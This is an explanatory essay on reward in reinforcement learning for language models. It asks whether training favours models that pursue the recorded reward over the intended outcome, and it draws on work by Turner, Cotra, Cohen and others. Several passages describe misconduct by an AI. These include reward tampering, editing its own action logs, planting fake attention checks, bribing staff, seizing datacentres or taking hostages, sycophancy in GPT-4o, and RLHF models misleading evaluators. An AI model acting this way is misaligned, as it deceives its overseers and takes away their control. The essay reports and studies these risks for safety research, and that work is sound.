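# Why only the recorded reward fits every training episode, and what that shows about the goal an AI learns

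## What lies between the outcome developers want and the change to the model?

In reinforcement learning, a computer system attempts a task, something scores the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the system so that behaviour which scored well becomes more likely. Developers of large language models first train a network to predict text, usually go on to train it on examples of the behaviour they want, and only then apply reinforcement learning. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book about failed training runs, sorts the stages after text prediction by what judges the output. Imitation of examples teaches form, preference tuning uses a learned judge of taste, and reinforcement learning with "verifiable rewards" uses a program, such as a unit test (a small piece of code that checks whether another piece of code gives the right answer).

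Several steps come between what a developer wants and the change to the network, and they are easiest to see in one attempt at one task.

### One episode of bug repair

Suppose a calendar library returns the wrong weekday for dates after 29 February in leap years. The developers of a coding agent, a language model that can read files, run commands and edit code, turn this bug into a training task. They put a copy of the library in a sandbox (an isolated environment where mistakes do no damage), write a prompt that describes the fault, and let the model work. It opens files, runs the code and edits some lines, perhaps undoing the edits later. *SWE-Universe* (2026), which trains coding agents on tasks from real software projects, allows up to 200 turns of interaction per attempt. The whole attempt, from the prompt to the final score, is called an *episode*.

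The *policy* is the model viewed as a rule that turns inputs into actions. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes it more exactly as mapping each state to a probability distribution over actions. The state is the information available to the agent, such as the prompt, the files it has opened and the last error message. The software picks the next action at random according to those probabilities. Two runs from the same prompt can therefore differ, which makes it possible for training to favor one over the other.

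The *intended outcome* is the result in the world that the developers wanted the task to produce, in this case a calendar library that gives the right weekdays. They cannot check every date by hand, so they rely on a test suite, say forty dates whose weekdays they know. The *grader* is whatever judges an episode, which may be a test suite, as it is here, another model, or a person. Its *verdict* is its judgement, which for the calendar is "all forty pass" or "some fail". Whether a patch passes is a separate fact from whether it achieves the intended outcome. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) points out that a model can pass the tests and still be wrong on inputs that they do not cover. A patch that handles all forty dates correctly may well fail on another date.

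Software then converts the verdict into a number and stores it. This conversion is a design decision in its own right, and projects make it differently:

- *SWE-Universe* uses the pass or fail from an evaluation script directly as the reward.
- *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) stores +1 if all tests pass and −1 otherwise.
- *An Iterative Test-and-Repair Framework for Competitive Code Generation* (2026) stores 1 only if the repaired program passes the test that it used to fail and breaks nothing that worked before. Anything else earns 0.
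- *ExecCritic* (2026) stores 1.5 for a patch that passes at once, 1.0 for one that passes after revision, and 0 for an invalid submission.

The same good patch could thus end up as a 1 in one laboratory and a 1.5 in another. The *recorded reward* is the number that the software stores for an episode and that the training algorithm reads when it computes the update. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on which motivations training favours, distinguishes the reward in the log files from the reward that the algorithm uses. Editing a copy of the reward in a log that the algorithm never reads does not change the model.

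Finally, the algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the network responds to an input. This adjustment is called *reinforcement*. It makes the actions taken in the episode more likely, or less likely if the reinforcement is negative.

### The update itself

In its basic form the rule is short. Lambert traces it to REINFORCE, an algorithm by Williams, and with one recorded reward for the whole episode it reads:

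$$\Delta\theta = \alpha \, R \sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the model's weights and $\Delta\theta$ for the change to them. At step $t$ of the episode, $s_t$ is the state and $a_t$ is the action the model took. The policy is $\pi_\theta$, so $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to that action in that state. The symbol $\nabla_\theta$ denotes a gradient, which is a list with one entry per weight. Each entry gives the rate at which the logarithm of that probability rises as the weight rises. $R$ is the recorded reward, and $\alpha$, the learning rate, is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. Lambert explains that the gradient gives the direction in which the action becomes more likely, and that the number in front of it measures how good the action was.

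A toy case shows the arithmetic. Let the policy have a single weight and a single choice, to rewrite the leap-year function or to leave it alone, and let it rewrite with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. For this policy the gradient of $\log p$ is $1-p$. Start at $p = 0.20$ with a learning rate of 0.5. If the model rewrites the function and the software records a 1, the weight rises by 0.5 × 1 × 0.8 = 0.4, and the probability of a rewrite goes up to about 0.27. A recorded −1 for the same action would have brought it down to about 0.14, and a recorded 0 would have left it where it was. So under this basic rule a project that records 1 and 0 learns only from its successes, while one that records +1 and −1 also pushes down whatever the model did in its failures. (Most current algorithms multiply by an adjusted number instead, for instance the reward minus the average for other attempts at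 the same task.)

The same $R$ multiplies every step in the episode. If the agent spent ten minutes reading an irrelevant file before it found the bug, a reward of 1 reinforces the reading along with the repair. The effect of useless steps tends to cancel out only over many episodes, because those steps also occur in failures.

The logarithm comes from rewriting the gradient in a form that developers can estimate. They want to raise the average reward over all the episodes that the policy might produce, $J(\theta) = \sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau) R(\tau)$, where $\tau$ is a complete episode and $p_\theta(\tau)$ is its probability. They can't list every possible episode, but the identity $\nabla_\theta p_\theta = p_\theta \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta$ turns the gradient of the sum into an average of $R(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tau)$, which they can estimate by sampling episodes from the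 model. The probability of an episode is the product of the chance of drawing its prompt, the policy's probability for each action, and the probability of each response by the sandbox. The logarithm turns this product into a sum in which only the policy's terms depend on $\theta$, so the other terms vanish from the gradient. The algorithm therefore needs the text of the episode and its reward, but no description of the sandbox, the test suite or the bug.

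### Where human approval enters

No person looked at the calendar patch, so *human approval* did not affect its reward. Human approval here means what the responsible people think of an episode, whether or not anyone asks them. In other training setups, it does affect the reward.

In the simplest case, a person grades the model. Cotra, in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, imagines a model that gets positive reward when human evaluators believe it answered a question truthfully or helpfully, and negative reward when they believe it answered falsely or with too much confidence. The reward then depends directly on the evaluators' beliefs, and the truth of the answer affects it only by influencing those beliefs.

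People cannot read every answer in a large training run, so developers often train a *reward model*, a second network that predicts human preferences. Raters see two answers to the same prompt and choose one. The reward model gives each answer a score $r$, and its training reduces the following quantity, which Lambert lists as the standard formula:

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big)$$

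Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ the answer the rater chose, $y_r$ the answer the rater rejected, and $\sigma$ a function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the two scores are equal, $L$ is about 0.69; if the chosen answer leads by 2 points, $L$ falls to about 0.13. Once trained, the reward model scores answers without human raters. For InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that set the pattern for this method, Lambert gives 33,000 prompts for training the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning that followed. In that later stage, each score is a prediction of approval, fitted to people's earlier judgments of other answers. Someone might well have disliked a particular answer that scored highly, but that opinion could not affect the score. The prediction is also coarse. Lambert writes that, at best, it compresses a reward with many dimensions into a single number.

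When the reward comes only from automated tests, human approval plays no part in the episode. People still choose the tasks and often write the tests, though *CodeMidas* (2026) takes its rewards from synthesised tests and uses no reward model. If a reviewer opens the calendar patch a week later and dislikes it, the patch has caused both the test result and the reviewer's reaction, but neither of these has caused the other.

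Many systems mix these arrangements. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes a coding agent whose reward is the number of test cases passed plus a reward model's score, so two branches run from the agent's code and join at the sum. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) judges web pages with written rubrics and with a second agent that clicks through the page in a live browser, and concludes that no single reward strategy is enough for coding agents. An accurate causal diagram would have forks and joins, but we can still call a quantity *proximal* when it lies near the weight update and *distal* when it lies further back. The working library is therefore distal and the stored number proximal. The optimiser works the same way whichever branches produced the reward. Wolfe notes in *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)* that learned and rule-based rewards differ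 in how developers assign the reward, and that any of the usual algorithms can turn either kind into an update.

### Training signal and learned goal

The reward in the formula is a multiplier that the algorithm applies after the episode has ended. In ordinary English, a reward is something its recipient wants, but a model can complete its training without this number ever appearing in its input, because the states $s_t$ don't include the reward unless someone puts it there.

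In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater". He describes a person who presses a button whenever an agent puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens the computations that led the agent to do this, such as a tendency to grab trash when it is in view. If the agent later works out that the button causes these updates, it will not necessarily try to press the button, because the earlier presses did not strengthen thoughts about the button. Turner accepts that an agent could come to value reward, but he argues that we should not expect this by default. He later stressed that his claim concerns only the reward signal itself.

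Cotra expects a different result from similar training. A capable model would understand how its scores are produced, including the psychology of the people involved. On some episodes, acting on that understanding would score higher than honest obedience, so training would push the model to do so. Cotra also notes that "maximise reward" is ambiguous. The model might care about the number in some datacentre, about certain people entering a positive number, or about those people believing that it does a good job. Each of these is a *candidate target*, meaning a quantity in the chain that the trained model might pursue. The grader's verdict and the intended outcome are also candidate targets.

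*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* defines an "X-seeker" as a model that favours actions it believes will lead to X. This definition does not assume that the network contains a distinct component that represents the goal. A *reward-seeker* chooses actions because it expects them to be rewarded, and an *outcome-seeker* chooses them because it expects them to bring about the intended outcome.

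A training signal can leave a model with a goal that nobody intended, even in a simple game. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites the example of an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right. While the coin stayed there, nobody could tell from the agent's score that it was not pursuing the coin.

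The distinction is just as invisible on most calendar episodes. The bug goes away, the tests pass, the software stores a 1, and any reviewer would be satisfied. A reward-seeker and an outcome-seeker can write the same patch and receive the same update. But suppose one of the forty weekdays in the test suite is wrong. The outcome-seeker repairs the calendar correctly and fails, while a reward-seeker that spots the mistake passes by adding a special case for that date.

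After training, the two can differ much more, since users will run the agent on code that has no test suite and where no software stores a number. An outcome-seeker can still aim for a working program there. A reward-seeker's behaviour is harder to predict, and Højmark and colleagues, whose own experiments try to detect such models, warn that it may generalise badly where grading is absent or no longer influences the model. A reward-seeker would also make safety evaluations unreliable, because it would do well on them by behaving well whenever it thinks a grader rewards good behaviour. Cotra considers what the candidate goals would lead to in a hypothetical system powerful enough to overrule people. Caring about the stored number would give it a reason to seize the datacentre, caring about who enters the number a reason to take hostages, and caring about people's beliefs a reason to show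 them faked records. That scenario rests on strong assumptions, but the faulty test already separates the two models without them.

The recorded reward matches what the algorithm reinforced in every training episode, while the grader's verdict, human approval and the intended outcome each fail to match it in some episodes. Does that make a model more likely to end up pursuing the recorded reward than anything else it could have learned to pursue?

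## Why does the recorded reward fit every episode?

A training algorithm can't inspect the calendar library, ask the reviewers or rerun the tests. It works from the text of each episode and one stored number. That fact is the starting point of an argument that training favours reward-seekers:

1. The algorithm computes each update from the text of the episode and its recorded reward, and takes nothing from further back in the chain.
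2. The grader's verdict, human approval and the intended outcome can therefore affect the direction and size of the reinforcement only by changing the recorded reward.
3. On some episodes an error comes between one of these targets and the record. A logging fault stores the wrong number, say, or a test suite passes a broken patch.
4. On such an episode the update follows the record. The episode is a miss for the target that the error cut off, and never for the record.
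5. So the recorded reward fits every episode, and a target that errors sometimes cut off fits fewer.
6. Other things being equal, a model is more likely to learn to pursue a target the more consistently that target agrees with what the algorithm reinforced.
7. Other things being equal, then, a model is more likely to learn to pursue the recorded reward than the verdict, human approval or the intended outcome.

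The first five steps describe training software and the errors around it, and only the sixth connects these to what a network learns. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), a paper on how training might produce unintended goals, uses nearly the same claim as the sixth step for its "key heuristic" for predicting the goals of advanced systems. For example, if supervisors assign rewards based on false beliefs, a policy may learn to be as convincing as possible, because this gets more reward than telling the truth. The paper also describes goals that correlate with reward because of the physical machinery that delivers it, whatever the reward function was meant to measure. Raising the stored number would be one such goal.

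### A single input

The first two steps are a claim about what the update depends on. Write $\tau$ for the text of the episode, $R$ for the recorded reward, and $V$, $H$ and $O$ for the verdict, human approval and the intended outcome. With the model's current weights held fixed,

$$P(\Delta\theta \mid \tau, R, V, H, O) = P(\Delta\theta \mid \tau, R)$$

In words, once you know the text and the recorded reward, learning what the reviewers thought or whether the library works tells you nothing more about the update. (Algorithms that subtract a group average also use the recorded rewards of other attempts, but they still have no access to $V$, $H$ or $O$.)

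The same holds for reinforcement learning methods that look quite different from REINFORCE. Q-learning, an algorithm by Watkins from 1989, keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of how much reward will follow in the long run if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. After each step it moves that estimate part of the way towards the value that the latest feedback suggests. Slightly rearranged, the rule in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) reads:

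$$Q_{\text{new}} = Q_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,\big(f_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - Q_{\text{old}}\big)$$

Here $Q_{\text{old}}$ and $Q_{\text{new}}$ are the estimates for the chosen action before and after the revision, $f_t$ is the feedback for the step, and $\alpha$ again sets the step size. $V(s_{t+1})$ now means the estimated value of the next state, not the verdict, and $\gamma$ sets how heavily that value counts. Suppose the old estimate is 0.5, $\alpha$ is 0.1 and the episode ends here, so $V(s_{t+1})$ is zero. Feedback of 1 raises the estimate to 0.55. If a fault changes the 1 to a 0 before it reaches the algorithm, the estimate falls to 0.45, however good the action was.

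The paper also considers a trainer who instead uses the feedback to mark whether the agent chose the action the trainer wanted. The formula doesn't change, and only the trainer knows what the feedback stands for. Q-learning treats the marks as rewards and converges on the behaviour that earns the most of them, which in this case is the behaviour the trainer had in mind.

### A thousand episodes

Suppose a team trains its coding agent on 1,000 bug-repair episodes and records +1 for a success and −1 for a failure. Each update makes an episode's actions either more or less likely. A candidate target fits an episode if the target was achieved and the actions became more likely, or if it was not achieved and they became less likely. The figures below are invented.

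| Candidate target | Matches | Misses | Cost in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded reward | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Grader's verdict | 998 | 2 | 21 |
| Human approval | 983 | 17 | 124 |
| Intended outcome | 968 | 32 | 204 |

On two episodes the logging software stored the wrong number, so the update went against the tests' verdict. Human approval and the intended outcome also fail to fit those two episodes. On another 15 episodes, reviewers would have disagreed with the tests, and on 30 the tests were wrong about whether the patch had repaired the library.

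The last column scores how badly each target explains the updates. An observer who has a list of all 1,000 updates and knows what happened in each episode could use this score to find out which quantity the updates follow. The hypothesis that the updates follow a particular target assigns a probability to the whole list. The score is one bit for each halving from a probability of 1, so a hypothesis that gave the list a probability of one in eight would score three bits.

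The hypothesis that the updates always follow the intended outcome is dead at the first miss, because it gave that update a probability of zero. To survive, it has to allow for noise. Let it say that an update follows the outcome with probability 0.968 and goes the other way with probability 0.032. Each match then costs $-\log_2 0.968$, about 0.047 bits, and each miss costs $-\log_2 0.032$, about 4.97 bits. Over the whole list that makes

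$$968 \times 0.0469 + 32 \times 4.966 \approx 45 + 159 = 204 \text{ bits}$$

A noise rate of 3.2% gives this hypothesis its smallest penalty. The penalty would be 227 bits at 1% and 210 bits at 5%. The hypothesis that the updates follow the recorded reward needs no noise. It gives every update a probability of 1, so its penalty is zero.

A difference of 204 bits multiplies the odds between the two hypotheses by $2^{204}$, or more than $10^{61}$. An observer's initial belief that the intended outcome was a billion times more plausible would offset only 30 of those bits. But the calculation treats the 32 misses as unrelated accidents. If they followed a pattern, a hypothesis that included the pattern could take fewer bits than one that treated the misses as noise.

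### What can a claim that is true by construction show?

The observer could have learned from the source code that the recorded reward would fit every episode. The recorded reward is by definition the number the algorithm uses to compute the update, so it has to match. If someone found an episode with a −1 in the log whose actions became more likely, the algorithm must have used a different number, and that number would be the recorded reward.

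The perfect fit is therefore true by construction in every training run. It held for the game-playing agent that learned to run to the right when its developers wanted it to collect a coin, and it would also hold for a completely faithful outcome-seeker. Since the fit has a probability of 1 whichever goal the model learned, finding it can't change the odds between those goals. The 204 bits are evidence about what drove the updates, not about what the model now pursues.

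Still, the claim means that no training episode will ever count against the recorded reward, however carefully developers choose the tasks and check the grades. At best, the goal they intended will fit the data equally well. Cotra makes a similar point about honesty. In Cotra's scenario, honest obedience can at best earn as much reward as deliberately playing to the graders, and only if training contains no situation in which the model could realise that dishonesty would earn more.

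Only the zero in the first row of the table is true by construction. The 2, the 17 and the 32 depend on how good the logging, the reviewers and the tests are. With flawless grading, all four rows would show zero, and there would be no gap between them on which to base the argument. The size of the gap is an empirical question, as is the claim in step six that the gap affects what a model learns. That claim requires training to favour goals in roughly the way the observer favours hypotheses. But gradient descent adjusts the probabilities of actions, without requiring the network to explain the list of updates.

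### Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's agent

In one setting, though, the agent itself weighs hypotheses about where its reward comes from. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, analyse an idealised agent that learns its goal from what it observes. They conclude that such an agent can never separate the reward, which is a message, from what the message is about. If people send it a large reward to show that they are satisfied with something in the world, the agent may conclude that sending the reward is what satisfied them, and "no observation can refute that".

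Cohen explained the argument at length in an interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. He begins by assuming away the problem of bad grading. Suppose we had a magic box with a screen that always correctly shows, as a number between 0 and 1, how good the world is compared with how good it could be. To train an agent with it, we point a camera at the screen, run character-recognition software on the image and give the agent the result as its reward. The agent starts without a model of the world, so it has to learn from experience how its actions change the reward.

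At least two hypotheses explain everything that it has experienced so far:

- The *distal* hypothesis is that the reward equals the number on the box.
- The *proximal* hypothesis is that the reward equals the number that the camera captures.

As long as nothing comes between the box and the camera, the two numbers are the same and both hypotheses fit perfectly. In the 1,000-episode example, each has zero misses and a penalty of zero bits. But an agent that pursues the number on the box will try to improve the world, while one that pursues the number in the camera image can also raise that number in other ways.

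Only a reward that differs from the number the camera captured could refute the proximal hypothesis. This can't happen in ordinary operation, because the software computes the reward from the camera image. If a software fault did make the two differ, the evidence would favour a hypothesis even closer to the agent, such as that the reward equals the number coming down the wire after the software has processed the image. Cohen mentions this as one of a class of such hypotheses. The distal hypothesis is easy to refute by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward then matches the number on the paper instead of the number on the box.

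One of the interviewers asked whether developers could use the paper to teach the opposite lesson, by putting it in front of the camera a few times during training and telling the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen answered that the developers would need some signal to mark those rewards, such as a button. The proximal hypothesis then becomes "the reward is the number that the camera captures, as long as nobody presses the button". This still fits all the data but is slightly longer, while the distal hypothesis hasn't changed. Cohen thought that enough additions like this might make the proximal hypothesis so much more complicated than the distal one that an agent would never consider it, and he said he would like people to study the idea. So training data might make the proximal hypothesis less plausible without contradicting it.

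### The six assumptions

Cohen and colleagues rely on six assumptions to conclude that a tie between two hypotheses leads to a dangerous agent, since the tie alone is not a reason to expect trouble. Cohen described these assumptions, and cases in which some of them fail, on the podcast Hear This Idea.

1. **A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about the origin of its reward at least as well as a human would.** Cohen imagines an agent that plays one unfamiliar video game after another, fifty rounds of each. To do well it has to use the first few rounds to work out what earns points, and the remaining rounds to earn them.

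2. **It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information.** If one hypothesis is a billion times more likely than the other and only the next five rewards matter, there is no point in testing them. If both are plausible, a test is cheap and the agent will be acting for a long time, it should run the test. Cohen does not think that this has to be true of every advanced agent, since he has himself designed one that violates it. That agent judges each plan by the worst result that any reasonably plausible model predicts, so it avoids doing anything radically new.

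3. **It has no strong built-in bias towards the distal hypothesis.** Cohen expects this to fail for a program that only plays chess. "I get reward when I win" is far simpler than a story about planet Earth, a computer that simulates a chess game and a process that evaluates the result. However, an agent that does useful work in the real world already needs to understand computers and cameras, and for such an agent the proximal hypothesis adds little complexity.

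4. **Testing the two hypotheses costs little.** An agent with many possible actions can usually find some cheap way to put a piece of paper in front of a camera. This assumption fails if the agent cares only about the next few rewards, because even a short experiment would then use up much of the time that matters to it.

5. **With a rich enough set of actions, it is probably possible to take control of whatever provides the reward.** As a setup in which this would fail, Cohen suggests shutting the agent in a sealed enclosure with the person who rewards it, letting it act only by displaying text to that person, and having it care only about rewards that arrive before the person leaves.

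6. **A sufficiently advanced agent can beat a weaker one in a contest, if winning is possible.** The weaker party here is humanity, which would try to stop it.

Given the first four, the agent runs the experiment, discovers that the reward follows the camera, and adopts the proximal hypothesis. The last two make it likely that the agent can act on this. According to The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, the agent could always spend more energy on keeping the camera capturing a 1, by protecting it from asteroids, cosmic rays and people who interfere. It would therefore compete with us for all the usable energy on Earth.

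The third assumption matters most for the question of fit, because both hypotheses fit the data equally well until the paper goes in front of the camera. Until then, the agent's choice between them depends on how plausible it found each one to begin with. If the distal hypothesis starts far enough ahead, a rational agent won't test it and will go on improving the world without ever learning that its reward came from a camera. Cohen considers this a real possibility for narrow systems but unlikely for general ones. Cohen and colleagues rest this part of their case on plausibility because fit alone could not support it.

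In the interview with Hear This Idea, Cohen was unhappy with the term "specification gaming", a common name for what happens when a system meets the literal terms of its objective but not its purpose. He said the term suggests that developers could avoid the problem by specifying the reward more carefully. The magic box is a counterexample, because the number on the box was always right and the proximal hypothesis still fitted every episode.

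Unlike most of the models in the previous section, the agent in this argument observes its reward. Theoretical work has long used this design. *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, which proposes a definition of intelligence for any kind of agent, includes the reward signal in what the agent perceives and gives the agent the fixed goal of receiving as much reward as possible. Such an agent can learn what to do only by finding out what causes its reward.

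The experiment with the paper establishes only a fact about the wiring. An agent that already cared about the state of the world could learn this fact and go on caring about the world. The result changes what an agent pursues only if the agent treats its reward as evidence about what it should pursue. Cohen accepts this condition, and argues that any agent able to master unfamiliar tasks on the fly must treat some of its observations this way. Whether this applies to language models, which usually get no reward in their input, is a separate question.

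### An apricot on a plate

Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, describes the same difficulty with a simpler task in Arbital's *Environmental goals*, an entry in an online encyclopedia. The developers want the agent to put one apricot on a plate. The agent receives video of the room and a reward signal from a person who presses a button whenever they see an apricot there. As long as the person presses the button only when there really is an apricot, learning to get the reward and learning to supply apricots are the same thing. Yudkowsky lists four ways in which they could come apart:

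- The agent makes cheap fake apricots that fool the person.
- It gains control of the button.
- It changes how a press of the button affects the signal it receives.
- It gains control of the signal itself.

Each of these four cases breaks the chain at a different point, from the link between the fruit and the person's belief to the agent's own input. The agent gets the reward in all of them. If the developers trained on such episodes, each would be another episode that the reward fits and the apricot doesn't. The developers intended there to be only one effective way to get the reward, but this was true only while the agent could do very little.

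Arbital turns the story into a small formal problem, which it describes as untested. Variables $E_1$ to $E_n$ describe the environment, with $E_1 = 1$ when there is an apricot on the plate, and $R$ is the reward. In the first phase, the developers restrict the agent's actions, for instance by clipping every number it outputs to the range from 0 to 0.5. This keeps the variables from $E_{m+1}$ onwards at zero, and the reward equals $E_1$. When the developers lift the restriction, the agent can change those variables too, and some settings of them produce reward with no apricot and less effort. The entry predicts that, with current methods, the agent would get its reward from apricots in the first phase and then switch to the easier ways of getting it.

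During the first phase, the apricot fits every episode, just as the reward does. For the agent to abandon the intended goal later, it is enough that this goal never fitted training better than the reward did. The prediction assumes that training continues after the developers lift the restriction, so that the agent can discover the easier methods and the algorithm can reinforce them. If the agent stopped learning after the first phase, the data don't determine what it would do.

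The entry also describes a false solution. Suppose the developers find that their agent keeps supplying apricots after the restriction is gone. If some element of the video always matches the presence of an apricot and the agent can't break that match, the agent may simply be pursuing that element. In the real world, a capable agent could break the match by putting a screen in front of the camera. An extra signal that reports tampering with the reward would only postpone the problem, because the agent would eventually be able to tamper with that signal too, much as it could with the button that Cohen discussed.

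### Which "reward" has the perfect fit?

In the apricot example, "the agent wants reward" could mean several things. Cotra's three readings of "maximise reward" (the stored number, what people enter and what people believe) correspond to three points on the chain. Cotra treats the differences as secondary, since a powerful enough system would have a reason to seize control under any of them.

The argument from fit depends on which reading is meant, because only the first, the stored number, fits perfectly by construction. If an agent cares about what people enter, its goal fails to fit whenever software garbles the entry, as the logging software did in two of the 1,000 episodes. If it cares about what people believe, its goal also fails to fit whenever someone presses the wrong key, or leaves the grading to a test suite whose result they would have disputed. Even the stored number needs a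 careful definition, because Cotra allows the record to be video or written feedback from which software later calculates the reward. Such a record would fail to fit if the software made a mistake in calculating the number the algorithm reads.

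## On which episodes do the other targets miss?

The miss counts in the 1,000-episode example came from invented figures, but real training runs have gone wrong at every link in the chain. As in that example, which link breaks decides which targets stop fitting. (Two errors can also cancel. If a test suite passes a broken patch and the software then stores that pass as a failure, the intended outcome fits after all.)

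### Between the verdict and the stored number

In 2019 a coding error at OpenAI broke this link for an entire training run. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, were teaching GPT-2, an early language model, to continue passages from books in a positive and happy tone. Raters saw four continuations of a passage and picked the best. A reward model learned from their choices, and reinforcement learning then used this reward:

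$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is the passage, $y$ the continuation and $r$ the reward model's score, which is the verdict. The second term compares the continuation's probability under the current policy $\pi$ with its probability under the original model $\rho$, and $\beta$ sets how much that comparison counts. This term lowers the reward for text that the original model would hardly ever write, which keeps the output readable.

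When the team reorganised its code, it introduced a bug that reversed the signs of both the reward and the penalty. Reversing the reward alone would normally have produced gibberish, but with both reversed, the run pushed the model towards fluent text that the reward model scored lowest. The raters' instructions told them to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, however cheerful it was. The model soon wrote only such text, even after the most innocent opening. The researchers were asleep and found out only when training had finished. They suggest that the run would have gone better if any rater had been able to stop it.

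The verdict, human approval and the intended outcome all missed on almost every episode in that run. The raters had judged correctly and the reward model had learned their judgement, but the algorithm reinforced the opposite. The recorded reward fitted every episode. The goal of writing whatever the raters liked least fitted almost all of them too, and that goal is about text rather than a number.

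The same project also deliberately made the recorded reward differ from the reward model's score on some episodes. The researchers wanted continuations that ended near a full stop, so the software gave a fixed reward of −1 to any continuation without one in the right place, even if the reward model would have scored it highly.

In neither case did the model interfere with its own reward. Cotra considers what could happen if it did. The *Appendices* to Cotra's essay imagine a model called Alex, in training at a company called Magma, and list security holes that it might exploit:

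- Alex edits the log of its own actions before the evaluators read it, for instance by correcting its failed predictions with hindsight.
- It writes something that looks like a routine instruction to the evaluators, telling them to enter a "thumbs up" as an attention check.
- It changes the software so that pressing "thumbs down" stores a "thumbs up".
- It bribes an employee to alter its rewards, by supplying ideas that will earn the employee a promotion or by helping them to embezzle money.

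The altered software and the bribe are the only episodes where a wrong number is recorded after a sound verdict. The edited log misleads the evaluators, so their verdict and approval still fit that episode, but the intended outcome doesn't. The fake attention check leads evaluators to enter a score that doesn't reflect their opinion.

Cotra is unsure whether a model would tamper in any of these ways during training, and calls this more speculative than ordinary attempts to get high ratings from graders. Opportunities to tamper may be rare, and people who discovered it would probably punish it severely. But a single successful attempt, even an exploratory one, would reinforce whatever led the model to try it.

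### Between the intended outcome and human approval

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company's published guidelines for its models explicitly discourage this behaviour.

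OpenAI trains its models on a weighted combination of reward signals, and this update added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that ChatGPT users give its answers. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It also believes that user feedback probably amplified the shift toward flattery, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a forum post, reproduces OpenAI's first explanation, which was that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

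In this case, "human approval" is at least two candidate targets. The users who pressed the buttons approved of the flattering answers, and so did most of those who tried the new model before its release. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company launched it because of the positive signals from users, then changed its mind within days. On a conversation in which flattery earned a high reward, these users' approval fits, but the considered view of the people responsible for the model misses, as does the intended outcome.

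This is also the company's own early assessment of an update that combined several changes. It does not isolate the effect of the thumbs-up signal or report how many episodes there were on which flattery earned more reward than honesty.

A controlled study can supply such counts if the researchers know the right answers. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models on two tasks. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a short program. Paid evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer or ten minutes to judge a program, without knowing whether it came from the model before or after reinforcement learning.

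Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness barely improved. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, evaluators accepted 30% of the wrong programs before training and 48% after. For the stories, the share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41% to 65% with one reward model and from 47% to 70% with another. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote more tests for them, so the rise wasn't due to less effort.

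The programming results show how a model can come to satisfy evaluators who took no part in its training. In a pilot study, evaluators mostly checked programs with a few simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. After training, some incorrect programs passed all of the evaluators' own tests, which had not been used in training. The code had also become harder to read, which made the evaluators rely even more on their tests.

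Later work has undermined the question-answering half of the study. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the training code and found that it cut the stories, which average about 5,000 tokens (pieces of words), to a few hundred. In about 86 to 88% of cases, this left too little text to determine the answer. The reward model did not see the story. When Chandna and colleagues used a newer language model, let it reason before answering, and gave both it and the reward model the full story, accuracy rose during training from 49% to 72%. Wen's team replied that limited information was part of the design, because human judges often work with limited information too.

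The critique by Chandna and colleagues is also limited, because they retrained models in only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human evaluations. When they cut the stories short again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. The missing text therefore explains the poor accuracy better than that pattern. On the programming task, they found that the software had cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions, but they did not rerun the training.

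The study's faulty setup is still an example of training episodes that the recorded reward fits and other targets miss. The reward model hadn't seen the story, so it could only judge whether an argument sounded right. Some updates therefore strengthened persuasive wrong answers, and the recorded reward fitted every one of those updates. The study no longer supports an estimate of how often this happens when developers give the grader the information it needs. Chandna and colleagues do not dispute that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead people, and they accept that this has happened in products trained on user feedback. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a related result from separate experiments. After training on feedback, more than 80% of a model's answers earned the top rating, while empty rhetoric, unverified claims and two other kinds of misleading language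 became more common on the Marketplace benchmark.

### Between the intended outcome and an automated verdict

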